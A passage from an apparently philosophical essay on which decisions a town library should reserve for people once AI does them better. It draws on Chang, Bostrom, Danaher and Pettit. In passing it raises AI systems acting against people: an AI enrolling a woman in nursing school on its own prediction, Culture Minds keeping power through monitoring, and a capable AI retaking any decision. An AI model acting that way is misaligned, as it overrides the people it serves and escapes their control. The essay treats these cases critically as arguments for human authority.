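Another reply is that some questions have no answer until somebody chooses. Perhaps neither nursing nor carpentry is the better career for a young woman who could be happy in both. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in such cases people can give themselves a reason for one option by committing to it. A town choosing between a quiet library and a lively one may be in a similar position.

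An AI might predict the young woman's choice with 95% accuracy, but if it enrolled her in nursing school on that basis, she would not have committed herself to nursing. The prediction may still help her as advice, as may a warning that she would hate night shifts. This reply fails when the AI can show that one option is better for her, which will happen with some choices that look like matters of commitment.

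People may also value the effort of deciding. They still play chess, even though computers have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where technology makes human effort unnecessary even outside work, in activities such as shopping, exercise and parts of raising children. He suggests that people could still do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals. Other people might also give them a purpose, for example by caring that a friend achieves something by her own efforts. This last kind of purpose is close to the apology, because the AI can't fulfil it for her.

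The legal scholar John Danaher goes further and defends something much like the playground. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, so society should hasten its automation. But he worries that automating the rest of life could block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of well-being. He considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, which he finds less attractive than it first appears, or pursue their goals in virtual worlds, which he favours. He also claims that much of what we call real life is already virtual. He told Mason in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* that humans are becoming obsolete in the sense that their activities will matter less, not that they will die out.

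Danaher and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an activity needs lasting consequences to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky complains that the games in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, however complicated, have none. Chess is some evidence for Danaher's view that an activity doesn't need them, since it shows that a better machine needn't spoil something people do for its own sake. But today's chess players also have jobs and children, so their experience doesn't show how people would feel if everything they did were like chess.

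Effort alone is a poor reason to give someone authority over others. If the librarian just likes the challenge, she could plan a festival for fellow enthusiasts and leave the town's programme to the AI. The case for reserving the town's programme rests on the first two replies. The programme is partly a choice about what kind of place the town should be, and residents may want one of their own to make it. Neither reply gives the library much reason to reserve stock orders for humans once the AI does them better.

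### Permission or freedom?

All these replies assume that the decision belongs to the person who makes it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived what he calls the republican idea of freedom, would ask who can take the decision away from that person. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at will. He later compared such a person to a horse whose rider loosens the reins but stays in the saddle.

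On this view, if a manager can give a librarian's events programme to the AI tomorrow, the librarian has permission to plan events but not the freedom to. The company that supplies the AI may also be able to end the arrangement with a software update. People in the Culture do almost anything they like, but according to the forum post about it, the Minds keep power through physical strength and monitoring. By Pettit's standard, the Minds are therefore these people's masters, even though they are unusually kind.

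Pettit's view allows the boundary to move. He thinks a law can restrict people without dominating them if they share control over it. The library could therefore meet much of his objection by allowing withdrawal only after notice, stated reasons and an appeal to someone independent of the manager. Where the decision matters to the whole town, residents could vote. The AI should also lack the means to take the decision back. For example, it might have no access to the function that cancels bookings, and staff would need to be able to run an event without the AI. That requires spare staff time and regular practice, which add to the efficiency loss.

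Voluntary commitments by AI companies do badly by this standard. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped midway. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. A published list of reserved decisions would be somewhat harder to withdraw than a private one, and a list written into statute would be harder still.

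Secure authority costs most when the person who holds it chooses badly. Suppose a new librarian's programmes lose the library an extra 40 euros a day. A manager free to replace her with the AI could do so tomorrow, but a 90-day procedure would cost the library 3,600 euros. If this happens once in ten years, the cost averages 30 euros a month, which is small compared with the 550 euros the library already loses by reserving events.

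Some harm must be prevented in less than 90 days, so the library needs separate rules for stopping a dangerous choice and for taking away the domain. The booking system can stop selling concert tickets at the hall's legal capacity, which applies a fixed limit without judging whether the concert was a good idea. For other dangers the library has listed in advance, the AI could pause a booking until a person decides, preferably within a day. If the AI could step in whenever it predicted serious harm, the librarian would keep her authority only as long as the AI's predictions were favourable.

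Any list will omit some harmful choices. If one gets through every 20 years and costs the library 5,000 euros, that adds about 21 euros a month. This reasoning doesn't apply to releasing a dangerous AI model, where a single mistake could outweigh everything gained by keeping the decision secure. People can still have authority over such a decision, but each of them should need the agreement of others who can refuse.

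Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit sets too demanding a standard for freedom. They argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who almost certainly never will interfere takes away little of it. This dispute matters more as AI improves, because a sufficiently capable AI might be able to take back any decision, whatever access the library had denied it. Carter and Kramer's view implies that people could still be largely free if the AI could be relied on to leave their decisions alone. Pettit's view seems to imply that they could not, which would be a reason never to build an AI with that much power.
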